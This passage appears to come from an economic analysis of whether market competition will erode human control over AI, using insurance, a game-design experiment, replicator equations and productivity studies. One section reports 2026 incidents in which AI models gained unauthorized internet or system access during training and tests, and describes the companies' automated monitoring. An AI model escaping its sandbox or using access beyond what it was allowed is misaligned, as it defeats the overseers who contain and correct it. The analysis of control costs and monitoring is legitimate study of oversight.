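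Insurance can make a human reviewer valuable to a firm even when she misses an error. The National Law Review article describes a hypothetical case in which an AI system writes up a patient's appointment and invents an important detail, and the patient dies as a result. If a doctor read the note and overlooked the mistake, it is an ordinary malpractice claim, which the hospital's policy should cover. Cover is less certain if the note led to a prescription without a doctor's review. The hospital therefore has a reason to keep a doctor in the process, though for insurance purposes it may matter more that she reviews the notes than how well she does it.

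Firms that don't keep humans in control may be able to buy specialist insurance for some uses of AI, but not all. Newsmax's *Who Covers AI Business Blunders?* (2026) describes Armilla, an insurer that tests AI models before insuring their users and avoids anything related to medical diagnostics. A firm's insurance may also fail to cover harm its AI does to others. Stewarts' *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026) explains that if a business's AI agent attacks someone else, the business's cyber policy won't automatically pay for the victim's losses.

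### Whether customers pay extra for human involvement

If customers will pay enough extra for a human decision, a firm can keep its reviewers without losing profit. In *Creative destruction*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) looked for such a preference in three studies of an experimental market for computer games. In the first, 296 people each designed three simple games by instructing an AI coding agent. They then stated how much of their earnings they would pay to play other games instead of the basic versions those games came from. In the second, 180 creative professionals designed more games, and in the third, 549 other people only bought them.

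For comparison, an AI model designed games without human input. It wrote one message to the same coding agent and could not test the result, while the human designers could test and revise their games over three rounds. Buyers in the first study would still pay more for the AI's games, an average of 47 cents compared with 37 cents for the human designers' games. The AI's games also beat the professionals' games in the third study. Both groups of designers had expected to do better than the AI.

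Conlon and Schwardmann tested whether buyers valued human involvement in itself by telling some of them who had designed each game. Across the studies, the AI's games had an advantage of 6.8 cents among buyers who weren't told and 6.0 cents among buyers who were, a difference well within what chance would produce (p = 0.79). Buyers who weren't told couldn't distinguish the two kinds of game, and those who were told remembered correctly 93% of the time, so the information was new to them and they noticed it.

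This is good evidence against a large premium for human work in this market, but an insurer may need only a small one. The p-value implies a margin of error of roughly 6 cents on either side of the 0.8-cent difference. A net control cost of 3% would be about one cent on a 37-cent game, and buyers could be willing to pay that much extra without the experiment detecting it.

Games may also be a poor guide to medicine or credit. A player knows within a minute whether a game is fun and loses very little if it isn't. A patient may not discover a wrong diagnosis for years, and a rejected borrower may never learn that the software made a mistake. Both might pay for someone who can explain the decision, hear an appeal and take responsibility for it. The people in the experiment also designed games themselves rather than reviewing an AI's finished designs before they went on sale, which would have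 been closer to what claims reviewers do.

Conlon and Schwardmann say that it is less clear how far their results extend to markets such as scientific research, and that buyers might care more about human work if they knew the producer. But even if customers prefer human decisions, that doesn't guarantee human control, because they can't easily tell whether a reviewer studied their case or just clicked "approve".

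### A rare, very large loss

Ordinary mistakes happen often enough for a firm to count them, but some disasters are so rare that human control can look like a waste of money for decades.

Imagine an industry in which human control costs a firm 2% of its capital each year. A firm without control has a 2% chance each year of an accident that destroys 80% of its capital. Control prevents all such accidents, and in other respects the firms are identical and just break even. There are three ways to compare them:

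- **Expected loss.** Without control, a firm loses 2% × 80% = 1.6% of its capital in an average year. Control costs 2%, so dropping it looks better.
- **Long-run growth.** The average logarithm of yearly growth, which determines how fast a single firm grows in the long run, is 0.02 × ln 0.2 = −0.032 without control and ln 0.98 = −0.020 with it. Keeping control looks better.
- **Results after ten years.** About 82% of the firms without control have had no accident and still have all their capital. Each of them is about 22% larger than a firm with control, which has paid out 2% a year. Dropping control looks better again.

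The comparisons disagree because they measure different things. Expected loss averages over many firms in one year, so it suits an investor with a small stake in every firm, who can offset accidents at some firms with savings at others. Long-run growth follows one firm over time, so it suits an owner whose whole fortune is in that firm. A firm that loses 80% of its capital has to grow fivefold to recover. The ten-year results include only what happened in that decade. It takes 35 years for most firms without human control to have an accident, so the typical one is ahead for longer than most managers' careers.

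Market selection would change this industry slowly. After ten years, firms without human control would have on average 85% of their original capital, and firms with human control would have 82%. If each group began with half the industry's capital, the firms without human control would then have 51% of the industry's remaining capital.

Imitation could work much faster. A manager who studies the largest firms to learn why they succeeded will notice that none of them has human control. The firms that had accidents are small or have closed, and few people study them. If a tenth of the firms that still have human control drop it each year to copy the leaders, about two-thirds of those that started with it will have dropped it within ten years. In an industry of 200 firms, half of which had human control at the start, the expected number of accidents would rise from two a year to more than three.

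A firm can't correct the mistake from its own record. Dropping control looks better on expected loss if the yearly chance of an accident is below 2.5%, but it improves long-run growth only if that chance is below about 1.3%. *Counting the Bandages* advises anyone who claims that review is unnecessary to have about 3/q clean audits, where q is the highest acceptable error rate. If we treat each year as an audit, a firm would need more than 200 years without an accident to show that its risk is below 1.3%. Together, the hundred firms without control build up that much experience in just over two years, but only an insurer, a regulator or a trade association that collected all their accident reports could use it.

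Insurance could reverse the result for long-run growth. If a firm that doesn't keep humans in control could insure fully against accidents for 1.6% of its capital a year, it would outgrow a firm that does. But if the insurer added more than a quarter to that price for its own costs and profit, keeping humans in control would be cheaper than buying insurance.

But insurers can spread losses only if they don't all happen at once. In *The coverage gap*, Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon says that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million from one company. They can't price a failure in a widely used AI model that causes thousands of claims at once. Such a failure would also hurt the investor with a stake in every firm, since no unharmed firms would be left to offset the losses.

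The case for control in this example depends heavily on assuming that it prevents every accident. If it prevented only half of them, long-run growth would be −0.036, which is worse than with no control. Control has to prevent about 63% of the accidents to be worth 2% a year on this measure. That may be difficult, because reviewers get little practice with rare events.

### What weak control cost OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

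The attack on Hugging Face harmed an outsider, but it was also expensive for OpenAI. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, and that its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays" to its research. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that the company did not restart its largest planned training run of this kind until 28 August, and that it delayed parts of the development and release of its Astra model.

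In September, another OpenAI model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI paused frontier model training for 11 days in response (The Tribune, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*). It also canceled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed safety tests (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*).

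Anthropic had similar trouble when its Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during security tests. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company paused outside security tests of unreleased models and stopped some of its riskier training for several weeks. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. That effort began in April, before the July incidents, so it is better evidence of the cost of prevention than of the cost of accidents.

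These cases show that weak control can delay a firm's own products, even before any court awards damages. They don't show that better control would have been cheaper, since neither company estimated the cost of its delays. OpenAI does estimate that its expanded monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the models being monitored. If running those models made up a tenth of a company's costs, monitoring would add about 2% to its total costs.

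Most of that monitoring is automatic. OpenAI's software inspects the models' activity continuously and passes anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. When these investigators find a likely violation of an important security boundary, they alert employees, who must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. At Anthropic, automated monitors flagged faulty training tasks that human reviewers then dismissed as false alarms, so some of the tasks stayed in use too long. The incidents gave both companies a financial reason to spend more on control, but much of that spending went to automated monitoring.

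## How fast market share moves away from higher-cost firms

An insurer whose reviewers cost 3% more than they save will tend to lose business to a cheaper rival, but this could take a few years or a few centuries. We can estimate how long using the replicator equation, which biologists use for competition between types in a population, if we know how much faster the cheaper firm grows.

### The replicator equation for two groups of firms

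Let H be the total sales of insurers that keep human control, and N the total sales of insurers that don't. If these totals grow at yearly rates g_H and g_N, the share of the market with human control, x = H/(H + N), changes at the rate

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(g_H − g_N).

*Persistence of Bounded Rationality in Financial Markets* (2026) derives the equation in this way for two kinds of trader.

This is true by definition, like the Price equation, when a firm's fitness means its realised growth, as in *Levels of structural change* (2020), a study of China's economy. It is a claim about selection only when growth depends on something else, such as cost.

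Let c be the net control cost. Selection responsiveness, A, is the difference in annual growth between two firms per unit of proportional cost difference. If A is 1, an insurer whose costs are 5% higher than its rival's grows five percentage points a year more slowly. The growth gap is then −A·c, and

dx/dt = −A·c·x(1 − x).

The solution is simplest in terms of odds, x/(1 − x), which shrink at the constant rate A·c. For a share to fall from 90% to 10%, the odds have to fall from 9 to 1/9, a factor of 81, which takes ln(81)/(A·c), or 4.39/(A·c), years.

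| Years for human control to fall from 90% to 10% of the market | c = 3% | c = 5% | c = 10% | c = 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = 0.1 | 1,465 | 879 | 439 | 146 |
| A = 1 | 146 | 88 | 44 | 15 |
| A = 5 | 29 | 18 | 9 | 3 |

These values of A are illustrative until we compare them with estimates. If firms that keep humans in control start with 99% of the market, it takes another 2.4/(A·c) years for their share to fall to 90%, which is 48 years when A is 1 and c is 5%.

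The cost gap may widen over time, since better software makes reviewers less useful. Suppose it starts at zero and grows by five percentage points a year. After t years the odds have fallen by a factor of e^(0.025·A·t²). With A at 1, the higher-cost firms' market share falls from 90% to 10% in about 13 years, by which time the gap has reached 66%.

### What makes a cheaper firm grow faster

A lower-cost firm can grow by reinvesting its extra profit. If two insurers charge the same price and reinvest everything they earn, the lower-cost insurer's growth advantage is its saving per claim divided by the capital needed per claim. A is therefore the cost per claim divided by the capital per claim. In the earlier simulation of two insurers, a claim cost about $20 and needed about $50 of capital, so A was 0.4. If both insurers paid out half their profits as dividends, A would be 0.2. If they reinvested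 everything and needed only $4 of capital per claim to expand, A would be 5.

The cheaper firm can also cut its price. A then depends on how many customers compare prices each year and how small a difference persuades them to switch. Contracts and habits limit how fast customers switch, however large the price difference. *Fashion, fads and the popularity of choices* (2016) connects the replicator equation for consumer products to a model that limits both how fast a product can gain users and how fast it can lose them. If only a fifth of policyholders compare insurers each year, the market share of insurers that keep humans in control takes about ten years to fall from 90% to 10%, even if all of that fifth switch to cheaper insurers.

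The three-year figure in the table is hard to believe because it requires the size of insurers without reviewers, relative to those with them, to multiply by about four and a half each year.

The cost gap could also depend on x. In *Persistence of Bounded Rationality in Financial Markets*, one of two kinds of trader has its greatest advantage when it is rare, so under some conditions the market settles at a mixture of both. The same could happen with insurers that keep human control if some customers will pay extra for a human decision. Suppose c is 8% when every insurer has reviewers, falls steadily as reviewers become rarer, and reaches zero when 20% of the market still has them. The share with reviewers then stops falling at 20%, because enough customers pay extra to support the remaining reviewers.

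### Splitting productivity growth into its parts

Economists often measure selection by splitting the growth of an industry's average productivity into three parts. The within-firm part comes from firms improving their own productivity, which is adaptation. The between-firm part comes from business moving to more productive firms, which is selection among existing firms. The entry-exit part comes from productivity differences between the firms that open, the firms that close and the rest of the industry.

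The size of each part depends on the method. Suppose two insurers each employ half of an industry's workers and settle 100 claims per worker each week. A year later, the first still settles 100, while the second settles 110 and employs 60% of the workers. The industry average has risen from 100 to 106 claims per worker.

One method uses the starting values. By this method, five of the six claims come from improvement within the second insurer and none from movement between insurers, since they began equally productive. The sixth claim goes into a separate covariance term, because the second insurer grew while it improved. Another method uses averages of the two years, which gives 5.5 claims within firms and 0.5 between them. Selection therefore accounts for none of the growth under the first method, or 17% if the covariance term counts as selection, and 8% under the second.

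Methods also differ in how they measure the contribution of new firms. If a third insurer opens with 10% of the workers and settles 105 claims per worker, entry contributes plus 0.5 when the insurer is compared with last year's average of 100, but minus 0.1 when it is compared with the older insurers' current average of 106. The length of the period also affects the result, because about half of new firms close within five years and many of the others improve. A ten-year comparison therefore credits entry with gains that yearly comparisons would count as improvement within firms.

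Dosi, Moschella and colleagues (2015), in *Productivity, market selection and corporate growth*, applied the two-year averages to 36,144 manufacturing firms in France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States between 2000 and 2007. They couldn't reliably identify entry and exit, so they compared only the other two parts.

In the median sector, the between-firm part made up 10% of productivity growth in France, 9% in the United States, 6% in the United Kingdom and minus 1% in Germany. The negative figure means workers moved on balance towards less productive firms. The between-firm part varied widely across sectors. It was 57% in French textiles but negative for textiles in the other three countries. Selection was no stronger in the United States and the United Kingdom, though many people consider their markets more competitive.

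These results suggest that adaptation changes industries much more than selection among existing firms does. But they don't give a value for A, because if every firm improves quickly, improvement within firms can be much larger than the between-firm part even when market share moves fast.

Dosi and colleagues weighted firms by employment, which would cause a further problem in a study of human control. An insurer that dismisses its reviewers may gain customers but employ a smaller share of the industry's workers. The decomposition would then wrongly show a shift away from a productive firm.

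### How closely growth follows productivity

A more direct test is whether more productive firms' sales grow faster. Dosi and colleagues measured productivity as value added (sales minus the cost of inputs other than labour) per employee. In each country's median sector, productivity explained 14% to 18% of the variation in firms' growth.

Changes in productivity accounted for almost all of the variation in firms' growth that productivity explained. A firm that became 10% more productive relative to its rivals typically grew about two percentage points faster that year. The level of firms' productivity explained only 0% to 2% of the variation in growth.

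This fits poorly with the replicator equation, in which a constant cost gap moves customers to lower-cost firms every year. If insurers behaved like these manufacturers, an insurer that dismissed its reviewers would gain some business in the year its costs fell and very little afterwards. A rival that kept its reviewers would be slightly smaller but would not keep shrinking.

Even the gain in the first year may not result from greater efficiency. If a manufacturer wins a large order and doesn't hire immediately, its sales and output per worker both rise, even though its methods haven't changed.

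To estimate A, we need the effect of a lasting productivity difference. Dosi and colleagues also compared firms' average growth in 2004–2007 with their average productivity in the same years and in the preceding period. Adding the coefficients for the two periods gives the extra growth of a firm that is more productive in both. In the median sector, the sum is about 0.01 in Germany, 0.04 in France and 0.05 in the United Kingdom and the United States. A firm in that sector with a lasting 10% productivity advantage therefore grew at most about half a percentage point a year faster.

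These figures are for output per worker, so they need converting into costs. If reviewers add 5% to an insurer's total costs, they add 10% to its wage bill when wages are half of those costs, and 20% when wages are a quarter. Output per worker falls by roughly the same percentage as the wage bill rises. The coefficients then give a value of A between about 0.02 and 0.2.

Dosi and colleagues think their estimates are more likely to overstate selection than understate it, because things they couldn't measure, such as research spending, probably raise both productivity and growth. But errors in measuring productivity would push the estimates towards zero, and so would comparing firms that don't really compete. Dosi and colleagues point out that a Fiat 500, an Audi A4 and a Ferrari belong to the same industry but appeal to different buyers. Among firms that sell to the same customers, A could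 be well above the industry average.

It is still unlikely to be 5 across a whole industry. Even if wages were only a quarter of costs, a value of 5 would require a coefficient of 1.25 on output per worker. A firm one standard deviation above its sector's average productivity would then outgrow the average firm by more than 60 percentage points a year, but the standard deviation of growth within sectors was only 20 to 40 points, depending on the country.

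Selection may be somewhat stronger among smaller firms. In the United Kingdom, productivity explained 16% of the variation in growth among firms with fewer than 250 employees in the median sector, compared with 9% among larger ones. The American figures were 19% and 13%, but in Germany productivity explained more of the variation among larger firms.

### Why higher profits need not lead to growth

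A cost advantage that doesn't attract customers can still increase profit. *Corporate performances and market selection* (Bottazzi, Dosi and colleagues, 2010) examined two ways efficiency might lead to growth. An efficient firm might win customers directly, or it might invest its higher profits in expansion, particularly if firms find it hard to borrow.

Using data on French and Italian industrial firms, Bottazzi and colleagues found that differences in efficiency led mainly to lasting differences in profitability. Growth was related much more weakly, if at all, to either productivity or profitability. Productivity in the same year explained only about 3% to 5% of the variation in growth. Their statistical method left out the effect of a firm's average productivity over the whole period, which is one reason Dosi and colleagues later used a different method.

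Winter raised the possibility, against Friedman, that successful firms might not use their profits to expand. If so, an insurer that keeps human reviewers might earn less than its rival for decades without losing much of the market. Its owners would bear most of the cost of human control, and its survival would depend more on how long they accepted lower profits than on its customers.

### The weakening response of American firms

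Decker, Haltiwanger and colleagues (2020), in *Changing Business Dynamism and Productivity*, asked why American workers now move between growing and shrinking businesses at a lower rate than in past decades. Possible explanations were that productivity shocks to individual businesses had become more alike or that businesses had begun to respond less to them. Decker and colleagues found that the shocks had become more varied, while employment had come to respond less to productivity.

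Their 2018 working version gives figures for manufacturing plants that we can convert to A. Productivity here means output relative to all inputs, so a 10% advantage means roughly 10% lower unit costs. In high-tech industries, a plant with productivity one standard deviation above its industry's average was about one and a half times as productive as the average plant. If such a plant belonged to a firm less than five years old, its employment grew faster than the average plant's by 13 percentage points a year in the 1980s, 16 in the 1990s and 9 in the 2000s. For plants of older high-tech firms, the advantage fell from 6 points to 5 and then to 3 over the same decades.

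Dividing each growth advantage by the standard deviation (about 0.40 on a logarithmic scale) gives A. For young high-tech firms, A fell from 0.4 in the 1990s to 0.23 in the 2000s. For older firms outside high tech, it was about 0.12 in the 2000s.

These values could be too low for a permanent cost gap. Plants typically kept only 60% to 70% of a productivity advantage from one year to the next, and a manager may not expand much in response to an advantage that will soon disappear. They could also be too high, because the estimates take account of a plant's current size. A small plant that becomes more productive may expand for a few years and then stop, but in the replicator equation it keeps gaining on its rivals indefinitely.

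A comment in Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* objects that the years after 2000 include the severe recession of 2008–2009, while the earlier years include nothing like it. In the 2018 version, Decker and colleagues reply that business dynamism was already declining in every sector before that recession. They also let the effect of productivity vary with changes in each state's unemployment. These controls make the recession a less likely explanation for the result, although they can't remove every effect of such a large shock.

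Decker and colleagues consider the most natural explanation for the weaker response to be a rise in adjustment costs, the costs of changing a business's size by, for example, hiring or dismissing workers. They estimate that the weaker response had reduced productivity in the American private sector by about 5% by 2013. It also means that a firm whose costs are higher because it keeps humans in control has more time before it loses its market share.

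American retailing is a useful check because large chains have visibly displaced independent shops. Decker and colleagues cite earlier research which found that single-shop firms' share of retail sales and employment fell from half in 1977 to a third in 2007. Large national chains, which were about 35% more productive, accounted for nearly all the change.

The odds of a sale going to a single-shop firm halved in those 30 years, so single-shop firms' sales grew about 2.3 percentage points a year more slowly than the chains'. At that pace, their market share would take 190 years to fall from 90% to 10%. If the whole productivity difference were a cost difference, A would be about 0.08. But if the chains' advantage was mainly in sales per worker, the difference in total costs was smaller, because shops spend most of their money on the goods they sell. If the cost difference were 5%, A would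 be nearly 0.5. Both values of A include the effects of shops opening and closing.

### Where real industries fall in the table

| Firms or plants | Approximate A | Years from 90% to 10% at c = 5% | Years from 90% to 10% at c = 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers in four countries, 2000–2007 | 0.02–0.2 | 440–4,400 | 73–730 |
| US plants of older firms outside high tech, 2000s | 0.12 | 730 | 120 |
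| US plants of young high-tech firms, 2000s | 0.23 | 380 | 64 |
| US plants of young high-tech firms, 1990s | 0.4 | 220 | 37 |

The evidence supports values of A between 0.1 and 1 in the first table, mostly toward the lower end. A could be 1 among close competitors, but none of this evidence supports a value of 5. With a net control cost of 3% or 5%, shifts in market share alone would take centuries to remove human control from most industries. Closures could speed this up if losses force firms to shut before they have shrunk much.

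All of these estimates describe firms before current AI, and most come from manufacturing. AI could raise A by making it easier for a successful firm to grow. A firm that rents software can handle more claims without buying much equipment or training many people, and it may avoid some of the management problems that slow a growing company. Customers could also use AI agents to compare every insurer's price each year, so fewer of them would stay with expensive firms out of habit. But long contracts and shortages of computing power could slow expansion.

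AI could change c, the net control cost, even more. If software cuts the cost of settling a claim from $20 to $2 and reviewers still cost a net 60 cents per claim, c rises from 3% to 30%.

But customers might not leave ten times as fast if c rises tenfold, because the policyholder still faces a difference of only 60 cents per claim, which may be tiny compared with the premium. If customers respond to the difference in dollars, A falls as c rises, and market share moves no faster than before.

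A widening cost gap could still make the shift much faster. If c rises by five percentage points a year from zero and A stays at 0.1, human control takes 42 years to fall from 90% to 10% of the market. With A at 0.4, it takes 21 years. A constant cost gap would have to be about 110% to produce the same fall within ten years at that higher value of A. Human control would then add a net $2.20 to the cost of a claim that software settles for $2.

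## Why inefficient firms survive, and how fast they close

In most industries, some firms have much higher costs than others. If competition quickly removed high-cost firms, those that remained would have similar costs. In *Product Substitutability and Productivity Dispersion*, Syverson (2004) used 1977 US census data to compare plants within 443 narrow manufacturing industries. He measured total factor productivity, which is output relative to all the labour, capital and materials a plant uses. In the average industry, the plant at the 90th percentile made 1.92 times as much from the same inputs as the plant at the 10th percentile. If both paid the same prices for their inputs, the less productive plant's unit costs were 92% higher.

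Economists call this spread productivity dispersion, and the American figure is fairly low. Syverson (2010), in *What Determines Productivity?*, reports that Hsieh and Klenow found average ratios of more than five to one in China and India. Fox and Smeets find a mean ratio of 3.27 across eight Danish manufacturing and service industries, so wide gaps also occur in richer countries and in services. Differences in method may explain some of the variation between countries.

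A net control cost of 3% is small compared with gaps like these. If insurers' costs varied as much as those of plants in Syverson's average industry, and followed a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, a median insurer that added 3% to its costs would fall only to the 45th percentile for efficiency. Adding 10% would drop it to the 35th, and adding 30% to the 15th. A well-run insurer could therefore pay for reviewers and still have lower costs than most of its rivals.

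### How much of the gap is measurement error

Productivity is the part of output that the recorded inputs can't explain, and Syverson calls it "a measure of our ignorance". If a plant has unusually skilled workers and the data show only their number, their extra output counts as productivity. Researchers also rarely know how many goods a plant made, so they usually use its revenue instead. This makes a plant that charges more because it has few local rivals look more efficient than it is.

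Random error can explain only part of the gap, because productivity differences persist. According to Syverson, plants typically keep 60% to 80% of a productivity advantage from one year to the next. Errors that are independent from year to year would not persist. So even if every plant's true productivity never changed, such errors could make up at most 20% to 40% of the measured variance. Removing 40% of the variance would still leave a large gap, lowering the American ratio from 1.92 to about 1.66.

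That calculation doesn't catch errors that repeat every year, such as those for a plant that always hires better workers. But correcting for prices can widen the gap. Efficient plants tend to charge less, so their revenue understates how much they produce, and Syverson reports that productivity varies even more when researchers measure physical quantities. Collard-Wexler and De Loecker (2013), in *Reallocation and Technology*, also found a wider gap between two ways of making steel in the United States. The newer method's estimated productivity advantage rose from 3.8% to 7.5% once they corrected for differences in the prices plants received.

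### Customers who don't switch to the cheapest firm

Syverson (2004) argues that inefficient firms survive because customers can't easily replace one firm's product with another's. Ice is much the same everywhere, but it is expensive to transport, so an efficient ice plant can't take customers from an inefficient one several hundred miles away. Some buyers want a speciality product, and others pay more for a familiar brand of bleach than for a chemically identical one. Delivery speed, product support and a long relationship with a supplier also keep customers from switching.

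His model shows how this determines the highest cost at which a firm can survive. A founder pays an entry cost, s, before learning what the new firm's unit cost, c, will be. The firm then operates only if it can cover its running costs. New firms keep entering until the expected profit is just enough to repay s. In the simplest case, with no fixed running costs, a firm's profit is

(c* − c)²/(4γ).

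Here c* is the cutoff, the cost above which a firm can't sell anything profitably, and γ is larger when customers respond less to differences in price. If possible costs are spread evenly over a range of width R above a minimum L, the condition for entry gives

c* = L + (12γRs)^(1/3).

Suppose the lowest possible cost of settling a claim is $18 and the cutoff is $22. An insurer that spends $20.60 per claim, including the cost of reviewers, makes a profit. If customers became eight times as responsive to price, the gap between the minimum and the cutoff would halve, lowering the cutoff to $20, and the insurer would have to close or cut costs. If they became only twice as responsive, the cutoff would fall to about $21.17 and the insurer would survive. AI agents that compare prices for customers might therefore threaten a firm with a small net control cost only if they made customers much more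 responsive to price.

Cheaper entry has the same effect as more responsive customers. If renting AI software instead of building a claims department cut the cost of starting an insurer by seven-eighths, the cutoff would again fall from $22 to $20.

Syverson's data fit the model's main prediction. Industries whose products are easier to substitute have less productivity dispersion and higher median productivity, even after he controls for several other possible causes. A comparison across industries can't rule out every other explanation, but his study of ready-mixed concrete compares local markets for a single product. Concrete plants in markets with less demand and fewer plants nearby differ more in productivity and are less productive on average. Distance doesn't protect an insurer that sells policies nationally from competitors, so it has to rely on brand, service and habit.

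### Management and slow learning

Weak competition lets inefficient firms stay open, but it doesn't explain why they remain inefficient. Management is part of the explanation. Nicholas Bloom and John Van Reenen surveyed firms and found that productivity was correlated with management practices, including how firms handle personnel. This correlation could arise because successful firms can afford better managers, but in the experiment with Indian weaving firms, help from management consultants led to lasting improvements. Other firms copied few of the new practices.

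Collard-Wexler and De Loecker calculate from a study of steel rolling lines that better personnel practices raised productivity by 2.7% to 3.5%. That is about enough to offset a net control cost of 3% from keeping reviewers. But good management gives the owner no reason to keep them, since the firm would earn even more without them.

Firms can also take a long time to learn that their costs are too high. In Boyan Jovanovic's 1982 model, new firms don't know how efficient they are and find out by operating. They may learn slowly if profits vary a lot from year to year. Suppose reviewers cost an insurer a net 60 cents per claim, while storms, fraud and court decisions make its cost per claim vary with a standard deviation of $2 a year. The insurer would need about 44 years of its own results to detect the 60-cent difference at the usual level of statistical confidence. It would find out much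 sooner by paying a random sample of claims without review.

### Why a less productive firm can outlast a more productive one

Customers' preferences can make an inefficient firm more profitable than an efficient one. Suppose one insurer spends $20 per claim and earns $21. A second spends $20.60 because people review its decisions, but earns $22 because its customers like dealing with a person and pay more for it. The second insurer handles fewer claims for each dollar it spends, but it makes $1.40 per claim while the first makes $1. If a price war cut both insurers' revenue by $1.20 per claim, the first would lose money and the second would still make 20 cents per claim.

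A researcher with data only on revenue and spending would probably misjudge the two insurers' efficiency. The first insurer earns about $1.05 for each dollar it spends and the second earns about $1.07, so the second would look more productive. If the first then closed, the researcher would conclude that competition had removed the less efficient firm.

Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson (2008), in *Reallocation, Firm Turnover, and Efficiency*, avoided this problem by studying industries where they could observe prices and physical quantities separately. Where prices were higher, productivity was lower when measured in physical units but higher when measured in revenue. Competition selects for profitability, which depends on both technical efficiency and demand. Earlier studies had therefore mixed two opposing influences on survival and understated how much each matters.

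The second insurer's reviewers add 60 cents in costs and a dollar in revenue, so its net control cost is minus 40 cents. Competition would not eliminate such firms, but they need customers who pay more for human decisions, and the experiment with computer games found no sign of a large premium of that kind.

Strong demand could also protect human control that customers don't value. A trusted name or a convenient network of agents might earn an insurer an extra dollar per claim, of which it spends 60 cents on human reviewers. Competition acts on the profit of the whole firm, so the insurer may survive without cutting the reviewers.

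### Why a firm with sunk costs stays open

A firm can stay open for years after it has stopped being worthwhile to start another like it, because some of its costs are sunk, meaning that it can't recover them by closing. In Syverson's model, the entry cost affects whether someone starts a firm, but not whether the firm keeps producing once the founder has paid it.

Suppose two insurers have each bought a claims system that costs $5 per claim over its lifetime and has no resale value. The first spends another $15 settling each claim, and the second, which uses human reviewers, spends another $15.60. If the price falls to $17 per claim, neither recovers the full cost of its system. But the second insurer still takes in $1.40 more per claim than it spends settling it, so its owner is better off keeping it open. It would close immediately only if the price fell below $15.60.

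The decision changes when the system wears out, because replacing it would cost the owner another $5 per claim. Replacement makes sense only if the owner expects a price of at least $20.60. So a firm with high costs may stay open until it needs new equipment, which could be many years away. An insurer that rents its software month by month has less money sunk in it and would face this decision much sooner.

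Sunk costs protect the firm, but they don't protect its reviewers, because the owner can stop paying their wages at any time.

### How often firms close

In official American and European statistics, about a tenth of businesses close in a typical year, and new and very small ones close most often. If half of new firms close within five years, they close at an average rate of 13% a year. Large industrial plants last much longer. Collard-Wexler and De Loecker found that an American steel plant operating in 1963 had about a 33% chance of still operating in 2002, which is an average closure rate of 2.8% a year. Some businesses close because their owners retire or find something better to do, not because the business failed.

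Less productive firms close more often, which Syverson describes as true of virtually every country, period and industry that economists have studied. Among the steel plants, the more profitable were less likely to close over the following five years. But how much human control adds to a firm's risk of closing depends on how many firms are already close to failing.

For a rough estimate, suppose that the least productive tenth of insurers without reviewers close each year, and that insurers with reviewers close at the same cost level. Assume also that, apart from the net control cost, both groups have the same spread of productivity as Syverson's average industry, and that ordinary changes in firms' fortunes restore that spread every year.

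| Net control cost | Yearly closures without human control | Yearly closures with human control | Years for human control to fall from 90% to 10% of the market |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 10% | 12% | 180 |
| 5% | 10% | 14% | 100 |
| 10% | 10% | 18% | 46 |
| 30% | 10% | 40% | 11 |

Closures could therefore remove human control within about a decade if human control raised costs by 30%, but would take well over a century if it raised them by 3%. The calculation probably overstates the strength of selection, because it assumes that productivity alone determines which firms close and that those firms are average in size. Many are small, so their customers make up less than a tenth of the market.

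The table also assumes that new firms are as likely as the survivors to have reviewers. If every founder started without them and new firms replaced a tenth of the market each year, firms with reviewers would fall from 90% to 10% of the market in about 21 years, even if reviewers cost nothing. Founders' choices would then matter more than differences in closure rates. But new firms rarely win customers that quickly. Between 1982 and 1992, when unusually many steel plants opened and closed, the new plants took about 20% of the market. At that pace, the same fall would take almost a century.

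### Chains and small shops in American retailing

Virtually all the growth in labour productivity in American retailing during the 1990s came from new establishments, such as individual shops, displacing much less productive ones that closed. Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan (2006) report this finding in *Market Selection, Reallocation, and Restructuring in the U.S. Retail Trade Sector*.

An industry can improve even when few of its shops do. For example, seven of ten equally sized shops might sell $100,000 of goods per worker throughout the decade. The other three sell $70,000 per worker and close, and three new shops of the same size that sell $110,000 per worker replace them. Average sales per worker rise from $91,000 to $103,000, or 13%, although no shop has changed how it works.

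This is almost the opposite of what Dosi and colleagues found among manufacturers, where improvement within firms mattered far more than movement between them. The methods differ, because Dosi and colleagues left out entry and exit, but the kind of change probably matters too. A national chain depends on central buying, warehouses and computer systems that serve hundreds of shops, and an independent shopkeeper can't adopt all that by reorganising a single shop.

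The retail result shows where productivity growth came from, not how fast customers moved. The shops that stayed open improved so little that replacement could account for nearly all the growth, even though single-shop firms lost customers slowly.

A new shop also isn't necessarily a new firm. When an established chain opens a branch and closes an old one, establishment data show an entry and an exit, though the company has survived by changing. Similarly, an old insurer could open a fully automated office and gradually close the one with human reviewers. In a study of offices, this would count as selection, even though the company had adapted.

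### Steel minimills

Steel is a better test of how quickly a cheaper production method can take over, because the product hardly changed. Traditional integrated mills make pig iron from iron ore, coke and limestone in a blast furnace, then turn it into steel in a second furnace. Minimills melt scrap in an electric furnace and can operate efficiently at a much smaller scale, so a new company can enter the market without building a giant plant. The first commercial minimill opened in the late 1950s.

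Collard-Wexler and De Loecker followed American steel plants from 1963 to 2002 and found that minimills were on average 7.5% more productive than integrated plants. The advantage was slightly larger among plants owned by the same firm in the same year, so better company management doesn't explain it. Productivity varied far more among plants generally, with a standard deviation of about 30%, so many integrated plants must have been more productive than many minimills. The average difference still changed the industry, so we shouldn't assume that a small net control cost has no effect just because other differences between firms are larger.

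The change varied by product. Minimills first made bars, which don't require high-quality steel. Their share of hot-rolled bar rose from 24% in 1977 to 40% in 1982, 68% in 1997 and 81% in 2002. The odds of a bar coming from another kind of plant fell by about 10% a year. At that pace, an older technology would take 42 years to fall from 90% of the market to 10%.

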